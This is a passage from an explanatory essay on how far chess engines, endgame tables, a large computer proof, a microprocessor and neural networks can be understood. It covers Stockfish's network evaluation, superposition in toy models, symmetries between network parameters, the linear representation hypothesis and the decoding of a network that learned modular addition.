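The average loss is (2 × 48.3 + 70.6 + 69.7 + 2 × 49.7) ÷ 6, or about 56 points. Each rook gains White about 28, so the total returns to 50. But the method needs scores for many strange positions. When the engine rejects one as illegal, Spinnato switches the side to move, and if that fails, he enters 50 per cent.

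Such values apply to only one position. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (*PAWN*, 2026) collected about 12 million of them by removing single pieces from positions in grandmaster games and having Stockfish 17 search again. They then trained other networks to predict the values. The best predictor that used only a piece's type, colour and square was off by 0.78 pawns on average. Adding information about the whole board reduced the error to 0.65 pawns, which is still large compared with the value of a pawn.

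Piece values are steadier when averaged over many positions. When Pálsson and Björnsson fitted piece values to the output of Stockfish 14.1's network over a sample of 100,000 positions, they got figures close to the textbook values of 3 pawns for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. These figures describe the network's outputs and don't mean that the network contains a 5 for rooks.

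They also reported that a weighted sum of the 13 old terms explained less than half of the variation in the network's score. The individual shares in their table should add up to the same figure but come to about 75 per cent, so the exact amount is unclear. Either way, reweighting the old terms leaves a good part of the score unexplained. King safety's share fell by the largest proportion, from 0.086 for the old evaluation to 0.019 for the network.

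Pálsson and Björnsson then looked at positions where the two evaluations clearly disagreed about who was ahead. The old evaluation often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king at once, while the network seemed better at predicting whether the attack would succeed. They conclude that the network has learned a more effective way to evaluate king safety. They may be right, but they don't identify the method, and the network could also be handling many kinds of attack separately, with nothing inside it that corresponds to king safety as a whole.

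Probes gave only limited help. All the tested concepts were easier to extract after the first layer than from the raw inputs, which suggests that training had organised the information usefully. But *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) found only a moderate correlation between how well a probe recovers a concept and how important the concept is.

### A new meaning for +1

A reported score of +1 used to mean an advantage worth one pawn. In version 15.1, released in December 2022, the Stockfish team redefined it as a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, because the network's evaluation had become much less tied to material, according to Stockfish's FAQ. On the new scale, a score of 0 means equal chances of winning and losing, with a draw almost certain.

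Stockfish's *WDL model* applies the definition to positions at move 32 in games that the program plays against itself at Fishtest's long time control, which is 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move according to the FAQ. Anyone can test the claim by collecting such positions and counting the wins. Against a much weaker opponent, +1 would mean a better chance of winning than the definition gives, and the FAQ notes that even a negative score could lead to a win.

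So the output gained a statistical meaning at about the time that the terms behind it were losing their meaning. The new meaning is arguably more useful to someone who wants to know who will win, and the old one was never exact, since mobility and king safety were also counted in "pawns". But a winning chance doesn't show why one side is ahead. Two positions may both score +1, one because of an extra pawn and the other because of an attack.

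A few scores still have meanings that the programmers assigned. For example, a score of 199.50 means that the search has found a way to force, in 50 plies, a position that an endgame table lists as won.

### What remains readable in the search

The search still assigns values by minimax, so a principal variation means the same as in Deep Blue, and an engineer with a full record could trace a chosen move to the position that determined its score. In Deep Blue the trail led on to patterns and their values. In Stockfish it stops being readable at the network. (Recent versions also correct the network's scores using patterns found during the search, which adds a step to the trail.)

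The search tree is also easy to misread. In plain minimax, a depth of 50 means that the program has examined every line of 50 plies. Stockfish discards or shortens most lines and extends a few. According to its FAQ, the effective number of moves per ply is about 1.5 at high depths, which gives roughly 640 million positions at depth 50, a tiny fraction of the full tree. Stockfish can therefore miss a short checkmate that a much simpler program would find.

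Maharaj and colleagues give the example of Plaskett's Puzzle, an endgame study that several grandmasters famously failed to solve. At depth 30, Stockfish 14 had Black ahead by 2.84, and the winning move wasn't among its top five. At depth 39, after 18 minutes, it had found the move and scored it at +3.99 for White. They trace the delay to a rule in the search. The winning line gives up a knight on White's third move, so the program probably placed that move near the end of its list, and it searches moves near the end less deeply. They could work this out from the rules of the search, without knowing what any neuron in the network stands for.

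The search also still contains hand-written piece values. In a forum discussion, *In what file I can find stockfish's evaluation?* (2024), Michael Chaly explained that they remained after the removal of the old evaluation because the search uses them to estimate exchanges and to skip lines that look hopeless. A knight therefore still has a fixed value in the search, but not in the evaluation.

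## Endgame tables and a microprocessor: known steps, little understanding

Deep Blue's builders knew what its numbers meant, while nobody knows what the numbers in Stockfish's network mean. But people can fail to understand a program even when all of its steps are exact and meaningful. Endgame tables and an old computer chip are both examples, though for different reasons.

### How a program builds an endgame table

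An endgame table covers every position with a given set of pieces, such as king and queen against king. For each position, it records who wins with perfect play. Many tables also record how long the win takes.

The program that builds the table works backwards from the end of the game. It starts by marking every checkmate. It then finds the positions where White can give mate at once, then the positions where every Black move allows such a mate, and so on, one ply further back each time. If White is winning, the entry for a position is

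White to move: 1 + the smallest entry among the winning positions that White can reach

Black to move: 1 + the largest entry among all the positions that Black can reach

where a checkmate counts as 0. The program does the same for Black's wins, and any position left over is a draw.

For example, put White's king on c5, White's queen on g7 and Black's king on c8, with White to move. White plays Kc6, which leaves Black only two legal moves:

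- After Kb8, White mates with Qb7, so that position has the entry 1.
- After Kd8, White mates with Qd7, so that position also has the entry 1.
- The position after Kc6, with Black to move, has the entry 2.
- The starting position has the entry 3, because White has no immediate mate.

This is minimax again, but it runs to the end of the game, so it needs no evaluation function. The 3 in this example is correct, unlike the 162 that Deep Blue gave its blunder 45.Ra6. Anyone can check an entry by comparing it with the entries one move away. If somebody changed the 2 to a 4, the check would fail, and a program that relied on the table might prefer another move to Kc6. Endgame tables therefore meet the standard that Yudkowsky and Soares set.

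It still helps to know what a table measures. Some tables give the number of moves to checkmate, others the number to the next winning capture or pawn promotion. Suppose White can either take Black's last rook and give mate on move three, or ignore the rook and give mate on move two. The second kind of table ranks taking the rook first, even though it delays mate. Some tables also leave out the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so a position they list as won may be a draw in a real game.

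### Wins that players cannot explain

A table for king and queen against king has about 40,000 entries, and each added piece multiplies that number by roughly 60. The complete tables for seven pieces, finished in 2018, cover about 424 trillion positions. The longest win also grows, from 115 moves with five pieces to 262 with six, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*. With seven pieces it is 549 moves.

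The 262-move win is an endgame of rook and knight against two knights. Lewis Stiller found the position in 1991 and counted 243 moves to the decisive capture; others later worked out the distance to mate. According to ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions*, this endgame has that many positions with White to move, and White wins 70.08 per cent of them. Every move in the long win is correct, but the pieces move around the board for hundreds of moves without any visible plan. One chess writer who played through Stiller's longest wins thought a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

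Suppose a player asks why White should begin the 262-move win with Ke6. The table provides a complete answer, which is that whatever Black replies, White can reach a position closer to mate, and can keep doing so until mate. But the player wants a reason that would also help in other positions, such as "keep the knights apart", and there may be no such reason.

Tables have also disproved some explanations that people had accepted. In 1851, Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops if the defender set up a fortress, a formation that the attacker cannot break. The tables show that the bishops generally win, in up to 78 moves, but they don't provide a new principle to replace the old one.

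People can analyze some long wins, though. The longest five-piece win is in the endgame of two knights against a pawn, which the theoretician Troitsky studied in depth and the French champion André Chéron took further. The tables confirmed much of their work. The grandmaster John Nunn has written three books based on detailed study of the tables. So people can sometimes extract ideas from a table, but they have to do it themselves, and it is far from clear that the 262-move win contains any.

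This supports the sceptic's suggestion that people understood Deep Blue through labels such as "own pawn on the file". A player can use that concept in other games. "White mates in 262" is just as exact, but it applies only to one position and its mirror images.

### A proof too long to read

Something similar happens in mathematics. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. Their programs split the problem into a million cases and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes.

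Each step is simple. *The Science of Brute Force*, by Heule and Kullmann, illustrates the method with a smaller problem, colouring the numbers from 1 to 9 red or blue so that no sum a + b = c of three different numbers is all one colour. Suppose that 1 and 3 are both blue. Then 2 must be red, because 1 + 2 = 3, and 4 must be red, because 1 + 3 = 4. So 6 must be blue, because 2 + 4 = 6, and 7 and 9 must be red, because 1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 6 = 9. But then 2, 7 and 9 are all red and 2 + 7 = 9, so 1 and 3 cannot both be blue. Six arguments like this replace a search through 512 colourings. The basic check on the large proof works in the same way. A program assumes that a claimed step is false, follows the forced consequences and looks for a contradiction.

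This took about 16,000 processor hours. Another team then rechecked all million cases with a formally verified program (*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, 2016). There is little reason to doubt the result, but it is hard to say why the limit is 7,825. *How Hard Really Is SAT* (2016) lists the seven triples that contain this number and finds nothing special about them. Heule and colleagues give part of a reason. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, and 625 and 7,800 have the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can have neither colour. But only the case analysis shows that those four numbers must be coloured this way.

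Heule and colleagues write that such proofs are "a giant heap of random information" to a human reader, and they leave open whether a readable proof exists. Heule and Kullmann argue that when people need to know whether a system is safe, a trustworthy answer matters more than understanding. That seems right for checking whether a particular circuit can fail, but it is less satisfying for anyone who wants to predict the answer to a new question. For example, Heule and Kullmann know that a valid colouring with three colours instead of two exists up to 10 million, but not whether there is any limit.

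### Studying a chip as if it were a brain

A short explanation may not exist for the longest endgames or the Pythagorean proof, but one certainly exists for a microprocessor, because engineers designed the chip from it. Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore used a chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* to test whether common methods from neuroscience can find an explanation that is already known.

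Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another group had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its 3,510 transistors and all their connections, and written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording ran the simulator while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Each second of simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data, and they could change anything in the simulation, which no brain researcher can do with a brain.

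Electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending the contents of two registers (stores that hold one number each) to an adder. It then reads the next instruction. The adder consists of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of this description the methods would recover.

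**Removing transistors.** The researchers disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game, because each is part of something simple, such as an adder, that the game happened to need while starting up. A researcher could mistake one of these for a transistor specialised for that game, such as a "Donkey Kong transistor". The experiment correctly identifies which parts are necessary, but not what each part does. Patching experiments on neural networks have the same limitation.

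Neuroscientists often measure how a neuron's firing rate varies with some property of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on in a microprocessor running a game and compared this with the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, yet the five they examined had no direct role in setting it. The correlation probably arose because both the picture and the computation changed between stages of the game. A probe trained on those transistors could pick up the same correlation and wrongly suggest that they help set the brightness.

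**Looking for joint activity.** Among 64 transistors, many switched together far more often than independent transistors would, even though most pairs showed little or no correlation, which would suggest independence. The researchers also averaged the activity over regions of the chip and found rhythms much like those in brain recordings. These rhythms are by-products of the computation and have no function in it.

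Granger causality tests whether the past activity of one region helps to predict the future activity of another. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly suggested that two independent parts of the decoder communicate. Even a perfect map of influences between regions would not explain what each region computes.

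Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors while the chip ran Space Invaders as a combination of six signals. Some of these closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are important to how the chip works, but knowing about them doesn't reveal that it is following instructions, or what the instructions do.

An earlier analysis of the wiring had similar results. It grouped the transistors into "types" by their connections, and some of the groups corresponded to different uses. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups don't show how the parts work together to carry out an instruction.

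The study leaves open the possibility that other methods could work. Jonas and Kording admit that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation instead of starting a game, which involves many operations at once. They also think that someone who understood binary arithmetic could search for an adder and might find it. Neural network researchers have an advantage here because they can choose prompts that differ in only one respect, such as one about the Louvre and one about the Colosseum. Still, methods that neuroscientists use routinely were not enough to understand the chip, even with complete data and unlimited access.

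### The missing level

The neuroscientist David Marr, with Tomaso Poggio, distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level is the problem the system solves. The algorithmic level is how it represents information and the procedure it follows. The implementation level is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure.

| System | Problem | Procedure | Machinery |
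|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Known | Known | Known |
| Endgame table | Known | Known | Known |
| 6502, from the data alone | Known | Mostly missed | Known |
| Large neural network | Known | Mostly unknown | Known |

Jonas and Kording knew that the chip was running games, and they had every transistor. They were missing the level in between, which includes the registers, the adder and the cycle of instructions. People who say we understand neural networks because we built them and know what they are for are usually talking about the top level, a network's purpose, and the bottom level, its parts. The middle level often matters most for predicting what a system will do. For example, a player who knows that a chess engine searches only three moves ahead can set a trap that takes four.

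Marr's levels also show how the chip differs from the endgame table. A programmer can explain the table at all three levels, but the endgame itself remains mysterious, and better tools for examining the program would not help a player understand why the moves work. With better tools for examining the chip, however, researchers could in principle have recovered its design.

### Are the labels doing the work?

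John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that programs with named parts only look easier to understand than neural networks. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A causal diagram looks readable. In his example, the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery.
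2. The mathematics doesn't use these words. Replacing them with random strings would leave every calculation unchanged. The same diagram could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which affects work the next day.
3. Interpreting a system means connecting the quantities inside it with things in the world.
4. A fair comparison therefore has to remove the labels and ask what each node stands for. This is as hard for a node in a diagram as for a neuron, and a label that reads "tree" doesn't make it any easier to check that the node reliably tracks trees.

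Wentworth concludes that such systems are no more interpretable than deep learning. He even sees an advantage in neural networks, because their lack of labels makes it obvious that we don't understand them.

The sleep example makes the second step hard to deny. The fourth step is more doubtful. A reviewer whose comment appears on the same page agrees with the main point but explains why the title is too strong. The reviewer compares a probabilistic program with M unlabelled parameters to a neural network with N that solves the same problem. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the program is obviously easier to interpret. But if M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, people will understand neither, so the program's smaller size hardly matters.

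The sprinkler diagram is easier to interpret because it has only five nodes. There are 120 ways to assign its five labels to the unnamed nodes, and the arrows rule out all but two. Those two differ only in which node is the sprinkler and which is the rain, and the probabilities for each season would probably settle that. But this works only for someone who already has the five labels, because the diagram doesn't rule out unrelated ones such as "bedrooms" and "exercise".

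The microprocessor study comes close to Wentworth's test, since Jonas and Kording asked what their methods would reveal about a designed machine without using its labels. The results mostly support him, because the methods didn't work even though the chip's design was orderly. But the group that photographed the chip labelled its regions and identified circuit structures, using both software and human judgement. Knowing what a register looks like probably makes it much easier to find one.

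Deep Blue's chip received a chess position and had circuits that detected the patterns named in its labels. The sprinkler model in the diagram has no part that detects rain, so someone has to enter whether it is raining. Even if someone erased the label "enemy pawn on the file" from the chip's design, an engineer could still find the wire that carries this signal and test it, without having to trust the label. Pawns can stand on six squares of a file, and each square can hold a white pawn, a black pawn or no pawn, which gives 3⁶ = 729 arrangements. If the label is right, the wire is off in the 64 arrangements without an enemy pawn and on in the other 665.

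The objection is stronger against a label such as "king safety". An engineer can confirm how the chip calculates that number, but can't tell from the circuit whether it measures a king's safety well. The builders set the weights for pawn shelter too low.

A neuron in a trained network also has a circuit, made of weights that anyone can inspect, and a researcher can test it on as many inputs as time allows. But Hsu built his circuits to detect patterns he could already describe, so each one had a short description. Training doesn't guarantee that a neuron will have one, and the most accurate description of when it switches on may be the list of its weights.

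## Toy networks that store more features than they have neurons

Someone could build a neural network the way Hsu built Deep Blue's chip, one pattern at a time, with one neuron for dogs, another for bridges and so on. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. They contrast it with a distributed representation, in which each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns.

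One of their examples is a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three neurons have the activations (1, 1, 0) for a chimpanzee and (1, 0, 1) for a gorilla. Training adds 0.5 to the outgoing weight of each neuron that is active for the chimpanzee. The score for "likes onions" then rises by 1 for chimpanzees and by 0.5 for gorillas, because the two patterns share a neuron. This generalisation is often useful, but further training has to correct it when it is wrong. Either way, the new weight on the shared neuron isn't specifically about chimpanzees or gorillas.

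Hinton and colleagues also warn that people who set every connection in a network by hand may think they understand it, but that this understanding "can often be illusory" if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of activity.

### Single neurons and random directions

If meaning lies in patterns across neurons, a researcher could study mixtures of neurons instead of single ones. A mixture such as 0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2 defines a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron. A single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on the others.

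In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared single neurons with random directions in networks that classify images. They found the images that most strongly activated each neuron and each direction. The images in each group looked alike, whether they came from a neuron or a direction. In a network for handwritten digits, for example, one random direction picked out mostly 5s and another only 2s. They concluded that single neurons were no better than random directions for finding meaning.

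But they judged the groups by eye, and looked only at the top-ranked images. Similar-looking images tend to produce similar activations, so the top of almost any ranking may seem coherent. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, used a stricter test. They collected images in which people had marked where 1,197 concepts appear, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit (in this kind of network, a neuron repeated at every position in the image), they found the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent, and measured how much these overlapped with the areas marked for each concept. They then randomly rotated the activations of a 256-unit layer, which turned every number into a mixture of the old ones. The number of different concepts matched by at least one unit fell by 80 per cent.

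The rotation destroyed no information. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers, the network classified 51.7 per cent of images correctly with a rotated layer and 51.9 per cent without. So a network can work about as well with mixtures, but single neurons in these networks were much easier to match with human concepts than random directions were. The matches were often loose, since an overlap of just over 4 per cent of the combined area counted as a match.

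A network may not use the features that people name. The essay in Communications of the ACM that calls deep learning a white box asks why anyone would expect to find a node for "wet nose". Some human concepts do turn up in single neurons, however. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports many such neurons, in networks that classify scenes and in networks that generate them. Other neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic.

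### Five features in two numbers

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to show how such neurons might arise. The input x is a list of made-up features, each of which is usually 0 and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, h, and tries to restore it:

h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

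Wᵀ is the table W with its rows and columns swapped. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature, and the network uses Wᵀ to read the features back along the same directions. Training reduces the squared difference between output and input, with more weight on important features. The researchers know the true features because they made them up, but they can't know the true features of an ordinary network this way.

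The smallest case has two features, x₁ and x₂, and a single number h to store them in. The network could store only one feature, or it could store both by setting h = x₁ − x₂ and using ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) as its outputs. If only the first feature is on, h is 1 and the outputs are 1 and 0. If only the second is on, h is −1 and the outputs are 0 and 1. If both are on, h is 0 and both outputs are 0, so the network loses both features.

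This is called superposition. The network stores more features than it has numbers to hold them, in directions that overlap. Superposition depends on the ReLU, which changes the unwanted −1 in the other output to 0. Without a ReLU, the same network never does better by storing extra features.

With five features and two numbers, the directions can form a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement when the five features were equally important and each was on 5 per cent of the time. To see how it works, give every direction the same squared length s and every output the same offset b. We want a fully active feature to come back as 1 and its two neighbours to come back as 0:

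s + b = 1

s × cos 72° + b = 0

Since cos 72° is 0.309, subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.691 × s = 1, so s is 1.447 and b is −0.447. A fully active feature adds 1.447 to its own output, 0.447 to each neighbour's, and 1.447 × cos 144° = −1.171 to each of the other two. After the offset and the ReLU, only its own output is above zero.

Now turn on features 1 and 3, which are not adjacent:

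- Features 1 and 3 each get 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, which the ReLU turns into 0.
- Feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 = 0.447.
- Features 4 and 5 each get 0.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −1.171, which also becomes 0.

The output shows both active features as off and an inactive one as on. The two hidden numbers are the same as if feature 2 alone had been on with a value of 0.618, so no later layer could recover which features were active. The error is smaller when two adjacent features are on, since both come back as 1.447 instead of 1.

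The result is exact only for a single feature that is fully on. A feature at half strength comes back as about 0.28, and one below about 0.31 comes back as 0. The features in the experiment can take any value from 0 to 1, so the trained weights are a compromise across those values.

Errors from overlapping features matter less when features are rare. To compare the pentagon with a network that stores two features perfectly and drops the other three, let every feature be either 0 or 1, independently of the others. For each dropped feature, the second network always outputs the average value. The squared errors, added up over the five features, are on average:

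| Chance that each feature is on | Pentagon | Two stored, three dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 50 per cent | 1.51 | 0.75 |

When each feature is on 5 per cent of the time, no feature is on in about 77 per cent of inputs and exactly one is on in 20 per cent. The pentagon makes errors only on the remaining 2 per cent or so, when two or more features are on, while the other network makes an error whenever one of its three missing features is on. At 50 per cent, several features are usually on at once and the pentagon does worse.

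### When superposition appears

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and five hidden numbers, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always on, the networks gave each of the five most important features its own direction and ignored the rest. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, first by giving pairs of less important features opposite directions, as in h = x₁ − x₂, and then by using more crowded arrangements that also affected the important ones.

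Some of these changes were abrupt. In the pentagon, making one feature rarer than the others moved the directions only slightly at first. But when it became rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions and the network dropped the rare feature.

Networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden numbers also grouped features into triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives some mathematical support for such shapes. It finds that, with two hidden numbers, regular polygons with five to eight corners are critical points, where the slope of the error is zero. Elhage and colleagues think this geometry may be too elegant to be true of real networks and is probably at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

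The hidden numbers in these networks aren't neurons in the strict sense, because no ReLU follows them. The researchers added one in networks with ten features and five neurons. Each neuron stored a single feature when the features were common. With rarer features, polysemantic neurons appeared, and some networks contained both kinds of neuron. This could explain why some neurons in image networks match a concept well and others don't.

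Here is a hand-made example with two neurons, A and B, and three features:

| Feature that is on | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Bridge | 1 | 1 |
| Spoon | 0 | 1 |

The network can recover the features with these outputs:

dog = ReLU(A − B)

bridge = ReLU(A + B − 1)

spoon = ReLU(B − A)

If a researcher sets A to zero while the input shows a dog, the dog disappears from the output. If the input shows a bridge, setting A to zero makes the network report a spoon. Both effects are easy to predict from the pair of activations but hard to predict from any label for A alone, such as "dog neuron". A's activation does not stand for one thing "and nothing else", even though the network is simple and fully visible.

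Networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, and the networks could do this for more features than they had neurons. But because the features interfere with one another, someone can distort the output for an important feature by making small changes to many inputs. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such changes. Real networks have a similar weakness, but it is unclear how much of it comes from superposition, and there are other explanations.

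### Relabellings that change nothing

Some changes to a network's parameters leave its output the same for every input. These changes, which mathematicians call symmetries, limit what anyone can learn by reading one coordinate.

The simplest way to change a network's weights without changing its output is to reorder the neurons in a layer, along with their weights. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that a layer of d neurons has d! orderings. One of Stockfish's 32-neuron layers therefore has about 2.6 × 10³⁵. A researcher who trains the same network twice has no reason to expect neuron 17 to have the same function both times.

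Rescaling is also possible around a ReLU, because ReLU(10z) is the same as 10 × ReLU(z). The counting network for XOR was

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and it computes exactly the same function as

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 0.2 ReLU(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10)

For the input (1,1), the second neuron's activation is now 10 instead of 1, but the output is still 2 − 0.2 × 10 = 0. The size of an activation therefore means little without the weights applied to it. A neuron's activation has no unit, unlike Deep Blue's scores, which were in hundredths of a pawn.

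If no ReLU or similar function acts on the hidden layer, its numbers can be rotated without changing any output. In the first version of the pentagon, feature 1 might have the coordinates (1.203, 0). Turning the whole pentagon by 36 degrees changes them to (0.973, 0.707). The outputs stay the same because WᵀW depends only on the lengths of the directions and the angles between them. The angle between two features therefore has a meaning in this network, but the first number has none of its own. A ReLU on the hidden layer normally rules out such rotations because it acts on each number separately, which gives single neurons a special status.

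In practice, some coordinates may be special even when nothing in the network's design makes them so. The residual stream of a language model is the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and in theory its coordinates should be arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why some of them are not. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a common training method that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains the idea with a thought experiment. If we rotate the parameters, train the network and undo the rotation, plain gradient descent gives the same network as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

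There may be other relabellings. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes several ways they can arise, and says it is unknown when reordering and rescaling are the only ones. But relabelling accounts for only part of the difficulty. For example, it can't turn the counting network into the difference network, because their outputs at (2, 0) differ.

### Are features straight directions?

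The toy model stores features as directions because its designers wrote h = Wx. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that ordinary networks do the same. There is good reason to expect this, since a layer computes weighted sums, and a weighted sum is enough to read a feature stored as a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists evidence that models represent many properties this way, including the sentiment of a film review, the latitude of a place and political leaning. In several cases, researchers also changed a model's output by adding or removing the direction.

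How well a linear probe detects a property sometimes depends on how the researcher defines it. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a model trained on move records from the board game Othello. Linear probes were right 99 per cent of the time about whether a stone was "mine", meaning that it belonged to the player about to move, but only 62 to 75 per cent of the time about whether it was black or white. This makes sense if the model represents "mine" and "Black to move" as separate directions. A stone is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move. Working out its colour is then a version of XOR, which no single weighted sum can compute.

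Even when a feature is a straight direction, the network may write it in one direction and read it in another, as *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves. For example, a network could store two features x₁ and x₂ as

h = (x₁, 10x₁ + x₂)

The first hidden number gives x₁, and the second minus ten times the first gives x₂, so the network recovers both features exactly. But it writes x₁ along (1, 10) and reads it along (1, 0), 84 degrees away. It also writes the two features in directions less than 6 degrees apart. This can't happen if all the writing and reading directions have lengths close to 1, so a researcher who finds a feature's writing or reading direction can't assume the other is similar without checking the lengths.

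Other features lie along curves. Language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and some represent numbers as points on a spiral. A small network that learns modular addition also uses circles. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which refusal and truthfulness each take up several dimensions.

The most detailed example is from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. To do this, the model has to keep track of how many characters are already on the line. When the researchers averaged its activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, mostly within six dimensions. A linear probe still explained 98.5 per cent of the variation in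 the count. A probe can do this without the averages lying on a straight line, just as height predicts the step number on a spiral staircase.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the curve. Removing those six dimensions made its predictions much worse where a line break came next, and had little effect elsewhere. In another test, on a line with 42 characters so far, they replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for a different count, within the same six dimensions. This changed whether the model broke the line.

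They explain the curve as a compromise. A single straight line would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart, and a separate direction for each of the 150 counts would take too much space. The curve bends back on itself so that counts fairly close together point in different directions, much as the pentagon fits five features into two numbers by letting the features interfere a little.

A sparse autoencoder, or a related tool for finding directions in a model's activations, represents the same curve as a set of features. In Claude it found ten, each active over a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65. Together they approximate the curve well, so both descriptions are accurate, but the curve is simpler. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on open models, also found features that responded most strongly in the middle of a range. Automatically written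 labels for these features often didn't describe their role in counting.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong hypothesis, that all features are straight directions, is almost certainly false for language models, but that straight directions approximate some features well. This seems right, though the weaker claim is hard to test. Lee and colleagues point out that if only some features have to be straight, any exception can be dismissed as a feature that didn't have to be. The definition is also loose enough that, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), even features that vary by angle are compatible with the hypothesis, as long as their strength varies linearly.

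Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify, for each claim, the model, the place in the model, the feature, the data, and whether the model uses the feature or a probe can merely read it. These details matter because, according to their survey, the mathematical arguments for straight directions mostly concern a model's last layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Nobody has fully explained this difference, but Jack Merullo and colleagues found a pattern that may help. In two language models, relations were roughly linear between things that often appear together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not between things that rarely do, such as companies and their chief executives.

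## Modular addition: a small network decoded in full

To decode a network whose features nobody chose in advance, researchers have to find the features and then work out what the network does with them. They have come closest with modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 makes 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 113, where the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 20 makes 7.

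The network is a transformer, the type that language models use. It reads three symbols, such as 100, 20 and an equals sign, and replaces each with a learned list of 128 numbers, called its embedding. An attention layer then forms weighted averages of information from the two inputs, using weights computed from those inputs. The result goes through 512 ReLU neurons, and a final table of weights turns their activations into a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The network has more than 200,000 parameters.

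Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of the training pairs right but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it became almost perfect on the rest too. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

### Adding by turning a circle

The procedure that Nanda and colleagues recovered has four steps, where p is the modulus:

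1. Place each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a has the angle A = 2πka/p, and the network represents it by cos A and sin A. It does the same for b.
2. Multiply these numbers to get the cosine and sine of the two angles added together, using cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
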